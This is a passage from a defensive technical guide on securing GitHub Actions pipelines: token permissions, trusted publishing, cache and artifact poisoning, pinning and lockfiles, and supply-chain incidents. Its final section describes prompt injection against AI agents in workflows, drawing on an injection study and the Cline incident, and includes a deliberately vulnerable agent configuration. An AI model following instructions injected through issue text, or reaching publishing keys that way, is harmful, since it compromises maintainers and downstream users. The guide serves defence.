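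That percentage overstates the danger. The team ran 39 of the overprivileged jobs and watched what each step did. In 38 of them, at least one step had a permission it did not use, but the number fell to 14 when the team ignored three read permissions that reveal nothing on a public repository.

Their tool, Granite, sets permissions for individual steps of a job. It is a modified version of the runner software that GitHub lets projects install on their own machines. A separate program keeps the real token, and each step receives a temporary identifier that GitHub would reject. When a step sends a request to GitHub, the program checks whether the step has the permission the request needs. If it does, the program forwards the request with the real token. Otherwise, it refuses the request. Granite can draw up the list of permissions by observing a job, but a person should check the list before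 enforcing it.

Moazen and colleagues tested Granite in several ways:

- They put a malicious action into ten jobs, using private copies of the repositories. All ten attacks worked on the ordinary runner software. Granite blocked them all, including seven that tried to get around it.
- In 42 overprivileged jobs, an average of six steps per job held write access and one needed it. Granite took write access away from about 83.3% of those steps.
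- Of 48 jobs they tried to run, 39 worked on both versions of the software and eight failed on both. Granite stopped the last one on purpose, because the job needed a kind of control over the machine that would have let a step reach the real token.
- Steps took 7.9% longer on average.

Cosseter, which another group presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, reads an action's source code without running it and infers the permissions it needs. Moazen and colleagues compared it with Granite on 178 pairs of a job and an action, but Cosseter had data for only 46. The two tools agreed on 33 of these. In ten, Cosseter listed a permission that Granite never observed, and in three it missed one that the action used. Two of the three misses involved actions that push a commit by starting a separate Git command, so the push doesn't appear in the action's code as a request to GitHub.

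Granite's own developers made this comparison. An extra permission in Cosseter's list may be needed in a situation that didn't occur in the test. StepSecurity's list covered more pairings (123) and matched Granite's observations in 105 of them.

Neither tool is a quick fix for a project where an agent often edits the workflows. Granite needs a self-hosted Linux runner, and someone has to observe a job again whenever its structure changes. Granite protects only the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so the keys and identities in a release job remain exposed.

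### Stored publishing keys and short-lived identity

A package registry has to verify that an upload comes from the project's owners. The traditional proof is a long-lived token, which the maintainer creates on the registry's website and stores as a GitHub secret. A stolen token works from any computer until somebody revokes it.

Anyone who can change a workflow that receives the token can also send it elsewhere. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who added code to workflows in many repositories to send PyPI tokens to outside servers. They obtained some tokens but don't seem to have used them, and PyPI cancelled all the affected ones. Such an edit may be a few lines in a file that maintainers rarely read.

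Trusted publishing removes the stored token. It relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. PyPI introduced it in 2023, and npm now offers it too. On PyPI it works as follows:

1. The maintainer registers a trusted publisher on PyPI's website, naming the GitHub repository, the workflow file and, optionally, an environment.
2. When the publishing job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
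3. The job sends this statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details, called claims, with its registered publishers.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that, according to PyPI, is valid for 15 minutes.

The workflow must grant `id-token: write` for the second step. Despite its name, this permission lets the job request an identity token but not write to the repository. PyPI (2023) shows that moving an existing job to trusted publishing requires only adding that permission and removing the stored password. The second version below also moves the build into its own job.

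```yaml
# Weaker: a stored key, in the same job as the build
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: pipx run build
      - uses: pypa/gh-action-pypi-publish@release/v1
        with:
          password: ${{ secrets.PYPI_TOKEN }}

# Safer: no stored key, and nothing but the upload in the publishing job
jobs:
  build:
    permissions:
      contents: read
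    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: pipx run build
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: dist
          path: dist/
  publish:
    needs: build
    environment: release
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: dist
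          path: dist/
      - uses: pypa/gh-action-pypi-publish@release/v1
```

The separate build job matters because any code that runs in a job with `id-token: write` can request the identity for itself, and 15 minutes is enough time to upload a malicious version. Scientific Python's guide also advises against building code in the release job. With the split, a malicious build tool can't publish anything itself, but it can still tamper with the files in `dist` before the second job uploads them, so the split doesn't make the package trustworthy.

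| | Stored publishing token | Trusted publishing |
|---|---|---|
| How long a stolen upload token works | Until someone revokes it | 15 minutes |
| Where it works | On any computer | On any computer |
| Who can obtain it | Code in any job that receives the secret, and anyone who can edit such a workflow | Code in any job that can request an identity token and satisfies the registry's rule |
| What the owner has to protect | The secret and every workflow that can read it | The publishing workflow and the rule |

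PyPI tells maintainers in its security documentation to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens", and warns that a weak workflow can be as damaging as a stolen credential. An agent's edit to a trusted workflow therefore needs the same care as access to an API token, even though the edit contains no secret.

### Trust rules that admit too much

The registry or cloud service decides which jobs to accept by comparing claims with a rule. In guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation, Larson writes that package registries must not rely only on the generic claims that every identity provider supplies. The issuer claim, for instance, is the same for every GitHub workflow. PyPI fixes which claims it checks, but a cloud account's owner usually writes the rule and may well ask an agent to do it.

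| What the rule checks | Who can obtain the credential |
|---|---|
| Only that GitHub issued the identity token | Any workflow in any repository on GitHub, including an attacker's own |
| The organisation | Any workflow in any of its repositories, including a neglected test project |
| The repository | Any of its workflows on any branch, including a branch that nobody has reviewed |
| The repository and the workflow file | That file, in whatever form a branch contains it |
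| The repository, the file and a protected environment | That file, once the environment's conditions are met |

Many projects stop at the fourth row. If a coding agent can push branches, it can change the publishing workflow on its own branch, and a run from that branch still has the right repository and file name. A protected environment closes this gap, because an administrator can restrict it to the main branch or require a named person to approve each run. PyPI calls the environment optional but strongly recommends it.

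Adding `environment: release` to the workflow protects the job only if an administrator also sets the conditions in the repository's settings and names the environment in the trust rule. If no such environment exists, GitHub creates one without any protection, and the job runs as before.

According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, the upload token is valid for every project that lists the workflow as a trusted publisher. This is convenient for a repository that contains twenty packages, but an attacker who takes over its publishing job can release new versions of all twenty.

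### Files that one workflow leaves for another

Running a stranger's code in a job with a read-only token and no secrets can still be dangerous, though for years many maintainers regarded it as safe. The job leaves files behind, and a more powerful workflow that uses them can bring the stranger's changes into a job with real credentials.

Caches are an easily overlooked way for one job to affect another. A workflow can store downloaded packages under a label called a key so that later runs can restore them instead of downloading them again. A run can restore caches from its own branch and from the default branch. When an ordinary pull request from a fork saves a cache, only later runs of that pull request can restore it. But a workflow on a privileged trigger such as `pull_request_target` runs in the context of the default branch, so any other workflow that looks for the same key can restore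 what it saves.

No setting in the `permissions` block stops a job from saving to the cache. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, by adnanthekhan, reports that even a read-only token and no secrets were not enough to protect Angular, Google's web framework. The attackers who tampered with Ultralytics' releases in 2024 also went through the project's cache.

Scientific Python's guide advises against caching in release jobs. The setting may be only one input of an action that installs a programming language:

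```yaml
# Faulty in a release job: restores files that another workflow may have saved
- uses: actions/setup-node@v6
  with:
    node-version: 24
    cache: npm

# Safe: downloads the packages again
- uses: actions/setup-node@v6
  with:
    node-version: 24
    package-manager-cache: false
```

The second version turns caching off explicitly because this action can enable it automatically for some projects. The release takes a little longer, but that matters little for a job that runs a few times a month. If a maintainer asks an agent to speed up the pipeline, the agent may well add caching to every job, including this one.

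GitHub is also changing its platform. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) reportedly includes a read-only cache among the measures it collects, and *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (InfoQ, 2026) notes that many of these measures change defaults rather than add options. Maintainers should check which triggers the cache protection covers before relying on it.

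Artifacts carry the same risk when a `workflow_run` workflow downloads what an earlier, unprivileged run produced. Suppose the first workflow tests a stranger's pull request and saves the results, and the second posts them as a comment:

```yaml
# Faulty: a stranger's files can replace the project's own script
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
- uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
  with:
    name: results
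    run-id: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.id }}
    github-token: ${{ github.token }}
- run: ./scripts/post-results.sh

# Safe: the files go into a separate folder, and the script only reads them
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
- uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
  with:
    name: results
    path: ${{ runner.temp }}/results
    run-id: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.id }}
    github-token: ${{ github.token }}
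- run: ./scripts/post-results.sh "$RUNNER_TEMP/results"
```

In the faulty version, the artifact unpacks into the folder that holds the project's code, so it can overwrite `post-results.sh` just before the job runs it. The safe version keeps the artifact separate from the code, but the script still has to treat the results as untrusted text.

Sometimes one workflow passes another only a short value. Fares and colleagues describe an August 2024 incident at the Azure Karpenter Provider, a project for managing servers in Microsoft's cloud. One workflow passed on a reference to code that an outsider had supplied from a fork. A privileged workflow then fetched and ran that code, and the project lost credentials as a result.

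Reviewers can find these routes by starting from the workflow with the strongest credentials and working backwards. They should list every cache it restores, every artifact it downloads and every workflow that can start it, then find out who can influence each one. An agent's pull request may affect the release workflow without editing it, for example by adding a small job that welcomes new contributors but also saves packages under a cache key that the release workflow restores.

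### The Cordyceps scan

In June 2026 the security company Novee, which sells AI-driven penetration testing, published a large scan for faults of this kind. It named the faults Cordyceps. The June findings at Microsoft, Google and Apache Doris came from this research.

Novee scanned about 30,000 widely used open-source repositories, according to Hackread's *‘Cordyceps’ CI/CD Flaw Exposes Microsoft, Google, Apache Repos to Pipeline Hijacking*. The scan flagged 654, and Novee confirmed that more than 300 of them, about 1% of the repositories scanned, were fully exploitable.

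Scanners often report patterns that nobody could exploit, but Falcon Internet, a hosting company, explains that a proof-of-concept attack ran to completion in each of the 300 confirmed cases. SecurityWeek's *Exploitable CI/CD Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Repositories to Hijacking* quotes Novee's list of outcomes, which were running an attacker's code, stealing credentials and compromising the supply chain outright. The cases differ in severity, because the first outcome is much less serious than the last. The "millions" in the headline is an extrapolation from a scan that found hundreds.

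The affected projects also included Cloudflare's Workers SDK, which developers use to build and deploy programs on Cloudflare's network, and Black, a Python code formatter downloaded 130 million times a month. An attacker could have stolen the tokens that Black uses for automation. Hackread reports that the projects have fixed all the flaws Novee tested. UT Austin RSOC recommends replacing credentials that never expire, like the Azure Sentinel key, with short-lived ones that have limited permissions.

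Novee argues that each workflow does what its author intended, and that the vulnerability "exists only in the composition", where untrusted data crosses into a privileged job. Hackread describes a low-privilege workflow that handles a stranger's comment or pull request and passes tainted output to a workflow with powerful keys. That would explain why such faults survive review, and why scanners that read one workflow file at a time miss them.

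The argument fits handoffs through caches and artifacts well, but not all of Novee's findings. SecurityWeek also lists command injection and faulty permission checks among the flaws. A reviewer can often see these flaws in a single file, as with the workflows that never checked who had written a comment. Novee also claims that coding agents are spreading these patterns, but a count of exploitable repositories can't show who wrote their workflows.

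## Checking third-party actions and packages

A job with narrow permissions can still do harm if the code it imports becomes malicious. The third check is to find out who controls that code and whether they can change it after the review.

### Tags, branches and commit hashes

The part of a `uses` line after the `@` can name a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A branch such as `main` points to its newest commit. A tag such as `v4` is a name the action's owner has attached to a commit. Only the hash always refers to the same commit, because Git computes it from the commit itself.

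GitHub looks up an action's branch or tag on every run, and owners often move tags on purpose. When they release version 4.2.2, they point `v4` at it so that users receive the fix without editing anything. *What should @v1 mean?* (Houwing, 2026) treats such a tag as an alias that the action's author has to maintain. Anyone with write access can also move a tag like `v4.2.1`, which appears to name one fixed release. GitHub (2026) warns that a moved tag can bring malicious code into a workflow without any change to the project's own repository, so its maintainers have no change to review.

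```yaml
# Mutable: the action's owner can point v7 at different code
- uses: actions/checkout@v7

# Pinned: always this commit (GitHub ignores the comment)
- uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1 # v7.0.1
```

The hash must be complete because, according to Houwing, GitHub stopped accepting shortened ones in 2021. Datadog Security Labs found that 71% of organisations never pin any of their actions.

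### How attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a pull request or commit changes. In March 2025, when more than 23,000 repositories used it, attackers made it print the credentials in the runner's memory to the workflow's log (CVE-2025-30066). On a public repository, anyone can read that log.

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, traces the attack to a different action, `reviewdog/action-setup`. The reviewdog project automatically invited its contributors to join and gave them write access, and its maintainer agreed that the attacker may have entered that way. The attacker pointed reviewdog's `v1` tag at malicious code for less than two hours. During that time, a workflow in the changed-files repository ran `tj-actions/eslint-changed-files`, which called reviewdog's action.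 The workflow leaked a personal access token that could write to that repository.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 18:42 | The attacker moves reviewdog's `v1` tag to malicious code |
| 11 March, 20:31 | The tag points to clean code again |
| 14 March, 15:10 | A workflow at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, runs a malicious version of changed-files and leaks a token with write access |
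| 14 March, 16:37 | A Coinbase maintainer removes the workflow |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker moves every changed-files tag to malicious code |

Unit 42 thinks Coinbase was the original target, because one malicious commit contained code that checked for Coinbase's repository. Coinbase told the researchers that the attack had done no damage. The attacker then widened the attack to other projects. In a post to a security mailing list, Esler (2025) counted 361 tags that pointed to the malicious commit, so even projects that had stayed on an old version for years received the new code on their next run.

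The attacker disguised that commit as one from Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates, and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request. The repository merged the bot's pull requests automatically. An attacker with a stolen token could similarly disguise a commit as a coding agent's in projects that merge the agent's changes without human review.

Far fewer projects leaked secrets than used the action. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs counted 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, of which 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and 218 leaked secrets to their logs. Some of the others had pinned the action, and some had run it before the tags moved.

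GitGuardian counted workflow runs instead, starting from 14,000 repositories that had recently edited a workflow containing the action. It found 1,104 runs in the attack window, and 276 of them showed signs of exploitation. Owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the true number may be higher. The logs exposed 603 secrets, and 77% of them were temporary GitHub tokens. The rest included cloud keys and Docker Hub passwords. Only 1% of the leaked secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them, which suggests owners reacted quickly.

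Pinning changed-files to a hash from before the attack would have protected its users. Only 30% of the edits in GitGuardian's sample used a hash. Pinning would not have been enough to protect the changed-files project itself. Even if its workflow had pinned `eslint-changed-files` to a hash, that action's code would still have called reviewdog's action by its movable tag.

Pinning also left users worse off if they had pinned the malicious commit, because they had to edit their workflows. Users of tags no longer needed to, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, because the owners had moved the tags back to safe code. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, listed five more reviewdog actions that might have been affected and told users to replace every exposed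 secret.

### What a hash does not fix

The reviewdog episode shows the first gap. Many actions are composite, which means their steps can call other actions. A hash on the outer action fixes only the text of those calls, so if a call says `@v1`, the code it runs can still change. Unit 42 found about 3,000 public repositories that depended directly on `reviewdog/action-setup`, and almost 160,000 at the last level when it followed the chain three levels further. These repositories were potential victims, and few of them would have run the code during the two hours.

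Packages that a script installs are also outside the hash. In the release workflow that builds a Python package, for instance, `pipx run build` can fetch a newer version of the build tool without any edit to the file. A project can fix the versions in a separate list:

```yaml
# Faulty: installs the newest release at the time of the run
- run: pip install build

# Safe: installs only the listed versions, and checks their hashes
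- run: pip install --require-hashes -r .github/requirements.txt
```

For JavaScript packages, `npm ci` installs the exact versions recorded in the project's lockfile, while `npm install` with a package name may pick a new version. Container images also have movable tags, as well as a fixed identifier called a digest.

Even a pinned action may download something unpinned, as the commenter woodruffw pointed out in the Hacker News discussion of gjtorikian's locking tool, *Gh-actions-lockfile*. For example, the action that sets up Python may use the version already on the runner or one released that morning, depending on how precisely the workflow specifies it. Reviewers should therefore check an action's inputs as well as its hash, and set an exact version wherever an input allows it.

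People rely on a comment such as `# v7.0.1` to tell which version a hash refers to, but GitHub ignores the comment and runs the code at that hash. If an agent updates the comment but not the hash, the line looks current but runs old code. An attacker could create the same mismatch on purpose.

A commit hash can also come from a fork. GitHub lets a workflow refer to a fork's commits as though they belonged to the original repository, so a line beginning `actions/checkout@` can run code that the checkout action's maintainers have never seen. Such a commit is usually called an "impostor commit", and Houwing credits the security company Chainguard with demonstrating the technique in 2023. The reviewdog attacker used it. Someone without write access to a project can create an impostor commit, but a workflow runs it only if the workflow file contains its hash or if somebody moves a tag to it. GitHub's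 page for the commit shows a warning that it belongs to no branch of the repository.

zizmor, a free scanner for GitHub Actions, has rules for most of these cases. According to zizmor's *Release Notes*, they include `impostor-commit`, `ref-version-mismatch` for misleading comments, `adhoc-packages` for packages that a script installs, and `unpinned-tools`.

### The tampered Trivy releases

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published a malicious release of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner that hackerbot-claw had broken into a few weeks earlier. According to Datadog Security Labs, TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish the release on GitHub, then changed the project's existing version tags to point to it. Workflows that named one of those tags ran TeamPCP's code the next time they started.

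The group did the same to KICS, which scans infrastructure settings for security faults, and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, on PyPI. The credentials for Trivy probably dated from the February break-in, which would mean the project had not replaced every credential the first attacker could have stolen.

Every project that called the Trivy action by a moved tag was exposed, even those that specified an exact version number. Trivy often scans software just before release, so its job may also hold the credentials used to publish the project. Projects had added Trivy to make their pipelines safer, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object to it.

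Datadog concludes that pinning can help stop attacks like this one from spreading. That is right for the moved tags, because a workflow pinned to a hash from before the attack would have kept running the old action. But Trivy is also a downloadable program, and a pinned action or a script that fetched the newest release could still have received the malicious one. Pinning actions would not have helped with the two LiteLLM releases, where projects needed to pin the package version.

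### GitHub's lockfiles

GitHub now has a remedy for nested actions. In March 2026 it announced a plan to record every dependency's hash in a `dependencies:` section of the workflow file (GitHub, 2026). The feature it released for general use on 28 October instead keeps the hashes in a separate file, `.github/workflows/actions.lock`. It is available on the Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans (GitHub, 2026).

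A maintainer creates the file with `gh actions-lock`, an extension to GitHub's command-line tool. van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, shows the result for a small workflow. The tool replaced the hashes in the workflow with readable tags and moved them to the lockfile. Shortened, the checkout action's entry looks like this:

```yaml
'actions/checkout@v7.0.1':
    commit: 'sha1-3d3c42e5...'   # the full hash stands here
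```

GitHub then runs the recorded commit even if somebody moves the tag. The lockfile also covers the actions that other actions call, and workflows that the project reuses from elsewhere. Each entry includes ID numbers for the action's owner and repository, which help detect a repository that someone has deleted and recreated under the same name.

GitHub's announcement does not explain what happens when the lockfile and the workflow do not match, which will happen if an agent edits only one of them. re_taro_ (2026) built a test repository to find out, as described in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか*.

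| Change | What GitHub did |
|---|---|
| The workflow calls an action or version that the lockfile lacks | Stopped the run before any job started |
| The lockfile names a commit from a different action's repository | Stopped the job before its first step |
| The lockfile names an older commit of the same action | Ran the older commit |
| The lockfile has an entry that no workflow uses | Ran normally |
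| Someone adds a workflow that the lockfile does not list | Ran it, following the tags |

Missing entries therefore fail safely, although the cause can be hard to find. The run's web page included an explanation of the error, but the command-line tool reported only a probable problem with the workflow file. An agent that relies on the command line could easily try to fix the wrong thing.

The older commit is more worrying because someone who edits the lockfile can choose a version with a known flaw while the workflow file still shows the newer tag. In re_taro_'s test, `gh actions-lock --verify` caught this mismatch. GitHub recommends running that check in the pipeline, but a pull request can change the job that runs it, so reviewers should make sure the check is still there.

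The last row matters most for projects that use agents, because an agent often adds a new workflow file, and the lockfile doesn't protect that file until someone enrols it. Administrators can prevent this with GitHub's "Require lockfile" policy, which applies to a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. An older policy requires full hashes in `uses` lines. An agent can't change either policy by editing files, and the same is true of the block on `pull_request_target`.

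songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応*, also advises calling actions stored in the project's own repository with a path that starts with `$/` instead of `./`. The job then takes the action from the commit that called it, not from whatever files are on the runner, and applies the right lockfile.

| Reference | Can the code behind it change? | Does it fix nested actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch or ordinary tag | Yes | No |
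| Tag of an immutable release | No | No |
| Full hash | No | No |
| Tag with a lockfile entry | Only if the lockfile changes | Yes |

An immutable release is a release whose tag GitHub locks after publication. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* recommends it as an alternative to a hash for actions whose authors support it. None of the four forms locks the tools an action downloads while it runs. GitHub also stresses that locking doesn't show whether the code is safe, so a pipeline locked to a malicious commit will run it every time.

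### The cost of staying on one version

A pinned workflow doesn't receive fixes automatically, so pinned copies of the checkout action missed GitHub's summer update. A project that pins everything and never updates the pins will gradually accumulate known flaws.

Update bots do most of this work. Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot both propose new versions as pull requests, and van Kemenade notes that both now update the lockfile too. songmu recommends Dependabot partly because the workflows on its pull requests run with restricted permissions. This makes the tests less likely to expose the project's secrets if a new version is malicious.

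The bots bring back some of the risk that pinning removes, since they propose whatever the action's owner, or someone with the owner's password, has just published. A waiting period reduces this risk, and since July 2026 Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version. StepSecurity noticed the changed-files attack on the day the tags moved, so a three-day wait would have been long enough. The reviewdog tampering stayed unknown for five days, but the tag pointed to clean code again by the first evening, so a bot that looked it up after the wait would probably have found the clean version.

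Delaying updates works only if versions are also pinned or locked. A workflow that calls an action by an ordinary tag gets new code as soon as the tag moves, regardless of the update bot's delay. The delay also postpones fixes, so maintainers should be able to skip it when a new version repairs a serious flaw.

For a job that holds a publishing key or can write to the repository, pinning third-party code is clearly worth the update work. That work comes to a few small pull requests, and the changed-files and Trivy attacks both reached users who had only run an existing workflow. Lockfiles are the better choice where they are available, because they cover nested actions and leave the workflow readable. Older scanners may still warn about missing hashes, as zizmor does before version 1.32.0, and an agent told to clear those warnings may switch the workflow back to hashes.

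### References that an agent supplies

An agent that writes a `uses` line from memory can name an old version, because its training data ends at some date and most public examples are older still. Many of those examples also lack a hash. In GitGuardian's sample of 85,000 edits that mentioned `changed-files` over six months, 70% did not use one. Researchers have measured the share of unpinned references in agents' own pull requests, but that measure doesn't cover references pinned to the wrong thing.

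An agent has to look up the commit hash for a version, because a model can't derive it from the version number. An agent that skips the lookup may invent a plausible hash. This is usually harmless because GitHub finds no such commit and stops the job, as in re_taro_'s test with a commit from the wrong repository. But if the agent copies a real hash from an outdated workflow or a fork, the job will run without an error.

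Invented action names carry more risk. A run fails if no repository has the name, but someone can create a repository under a plausible name and wait for workflows to call it. zizmor's `typosquat-uses` rule checks for names that resemble those of well-known actions, and a reviewer can open the action's page to see who owns it and who else uses it.

Agents may also copy the `dependencies:` section from articles written between March and October 2026, when it was still GitHub's plan. For example, Classmethod's article shows a complete workflow in that form. It is safer to tell the agent to write the exact version tag, run `gh actions-lock` and commit the generated file. The reviewer still has to read the new entries, since the tool records whatever the tag points to when it runs.

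## Checking workflows that run an AI agent

A maintainer may ask a coding agent for a workflow that itself runs an AI agent, for example to label new issues, review pull requests or explain why a build failed. Reviewers still need all the checks described so far, but a stranger may be able to control the workflow even if it pins every action, gives its token few rights and keeps outside text out of its shell scripts.

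In these workflows, a stranger's issue text goes to a language model that can call tools to read files, run commands or post on GitHub. Moving that text into an environment variable stops an ordinary workflow injection but not a prompt injection, because the model still reads the text along with the maintainer's instructions and may follow either.

The two steps below both ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to suggest a label.

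```yaml
# Faulty: anyone on GitHub can start an agent that can run any command
- uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
  with:
    prompt: |
      Suggest a label for this issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
    claude_args: --allowedTools "Bash,Read,Write,Edit"
    allowed_non_write_users: "*"
    github_token: ${{ github.token }}
    anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}

# Safer: only people with write access can start it, with one approved command
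- uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
  with:
    prompt: |
      Suggest a label for issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
    claude_args: --allowedTools "Bash(gh issue view:*)"
    github_token: ${{ github.token }}
    anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
```

Neither step contains a shell script, so a reviewer looking for expressions inside `run` would approve both. The safer version no longer responds when a stranger opens an issue, so a project that wants automatic replies to strangers has to instead limit what the agent can do.

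### How common the fault is

In May 2026 Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, gave this fault its name. In an agentic workflow injection, text from an outsider reaches an AI system inside a workflow and changes what the workflow does with its own rights. They describe two forms:

- In Prompt-to-Agent injection, the text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent uses them as the outsider wishes.
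- In Prompt-to-Script injection, the text affects the model's answer, and a later step uses that answer in a command. This can happen even if the model has no tools.

The team collected 1,035 actions, nearly all from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, and could analyse 1,033 of them. They used a language model to sort the actions, and its labels matched their own for 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100. Of the actions analysed, 160 ran an agent, 572 only called a model, and 301 did not use a language model. Only 21 had a setting that limits who can start them. The team also found 13,392 workflows that call these actions.

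To search the workflows, they built TaintAWI, a tool that tracks untrusted data through a file without running it:

1. It marks every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title or a branch name.
2. It follows the marked values from step to step and from job to job.
3. When a marked value reaches a model's prompt, it marks the model's answer too.
4. It records a fault if a marked value reaches an agent that has tools, or if a marked answer reaches a command that can change something.
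5. It discards the fault if a working guard keeps outsiders from starting the step. A sentence in the prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard.

TaintAWI found a dangerous path in 881 workflows. An effective guard blocked the path in 362 of them, so the tool reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Those 496 are about 3.7% of the workflows they searched. Without the third step, the tool found only 103 of the 496.

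Some of the 496 faults may be hard to exploit because of repository settings that the file does not show. The team tried to disclose 187 of the new faults and received 26 replies, and maintainers have accepted or fixed 24 cases so far. TaintAWI also misses faults. The team checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real faults, so the true total is probably higher. Those scanners found at most 78 of the 496, but this comparison favours TaintAWI because the 496 came from its own reports.

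The faults cluster around certain actions. The shares below come from dividing the study's counts.

| Action | Workflows that call it | Confirmed faults | Share | Can it limit who starts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| `google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| `anthropics/claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| `openai/codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
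| `anthropics/claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

People use these actions for different jobs, so the limit on who can start them may not explain the whole difference. But the guards also suggest that the limit matters, since an action's own limit protected 335 workflows, while only 56 had an effective guard added by the workflow's author. Authors mostly keep the action's defaults, so a reviewer should question any agent-written line that loosens such a limit.

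Many workflow authors had copied the same examples. Of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI reported, 93 reused an old GitHub template that summarises new issues. The template put the model's answer in an environment variable but still pasted it into the script. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but that did not change existing copies. More than 100 workflows followed a Google example with a different fault. Wang and colleagues did not record whether a person or an agent wrote each workflow.

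In 391 of the confirmed cases, an outsider could make the workflow change something on GitHub, often just a label or a comment. In 307 cases, some of which are also among the 391, the outsider's text could lead to a shell command or a tool call.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to reduce their workload. The workflow started Claude whenever someone opened an issue, and according to *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger it. It put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web.

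The job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` had restricted permissions, and the only other secret the job could access directly was the key for Anthropic's service. But the job could write to the repository's shared build cache. Cline's nightly release workflow restored files from that cache and had the keys for publishing to npm and two editor extension marketplaces. Those keys could also be used to publish ordinary releases. A stranger who misled the agent could therefore reach the publishing keys through the cache. adnanthekhan reproduced the first stage of this attack in a copy of the repository.

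| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | adnanthekhan reports the fault privately, and later messages also bring no answer from Cline's team |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache |
| 9 February | adnanthekhan publishes the findings, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person claims to hold working publishing keys |
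| 11 February | Cline reports that it has replaced all its publishing keys |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, on npm |

The release contained Cline's normal command-line program and one added line, which installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is not malicious and the rest of the package was unchanged. The release stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no unauthorised releases of its editor extension. Such a release would have mattered far more because many users receive the extension's updates automatically.

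Nobody has established who published the release or how they got the key. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the fault that adnanthekhan disclosed, but adnanthekhan calls the issue workflow the most obvious but unproven way in. Cline says the key still worked on 17 February because the company had deleted the wrong npm token when it replaced its credentials, leaving the exposed one active.

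Cline deleted the AI workflows for issues and pull requests, and stopped using the cache in workflows that publish. After the unauthorised release, it revoked the correct token and moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, told The Hacker News that maintainers who do this should also switch off publishing with traditional tokens. Otherwise, a forgotten token can still be used to publish.

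### What to ask about an agent step

A reviewer should first find out who can start the agent. This depends on the trigger, any `if` condition and the action's settings, where `"*"` usually admits everyone. An outsider who can both start the agent and write the text it reads can try to manipulate it without help from anyone inside the project. Allowing only people with write access to start the agent removes that direct route, but a maintainer may still ask it to review an outsider's pull request.

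The reviewer also has to check what text the agent reads. Searching the prompt for `github.event` is not enough, because an agent can fetch comments, changed files and web pages on its own. Some of that text may be invisible to the maintainer. Microsoft found injection attempts in public repositories that ran AI workflows from several vendors, including one hidden in an HTML comment.

Vendors and researchers differ on how much careful prompting helps. Wang and colleagues advise giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the stranger's text from the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads it. Microsoft advises stating in the prompt that everything in issues, comments and files is untrusted data, and naming the one task the agent should do. It treats this as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. Reviewers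 should do the same and never accept prompt wording in place of a limit on who can start the agent or what the agent can do.

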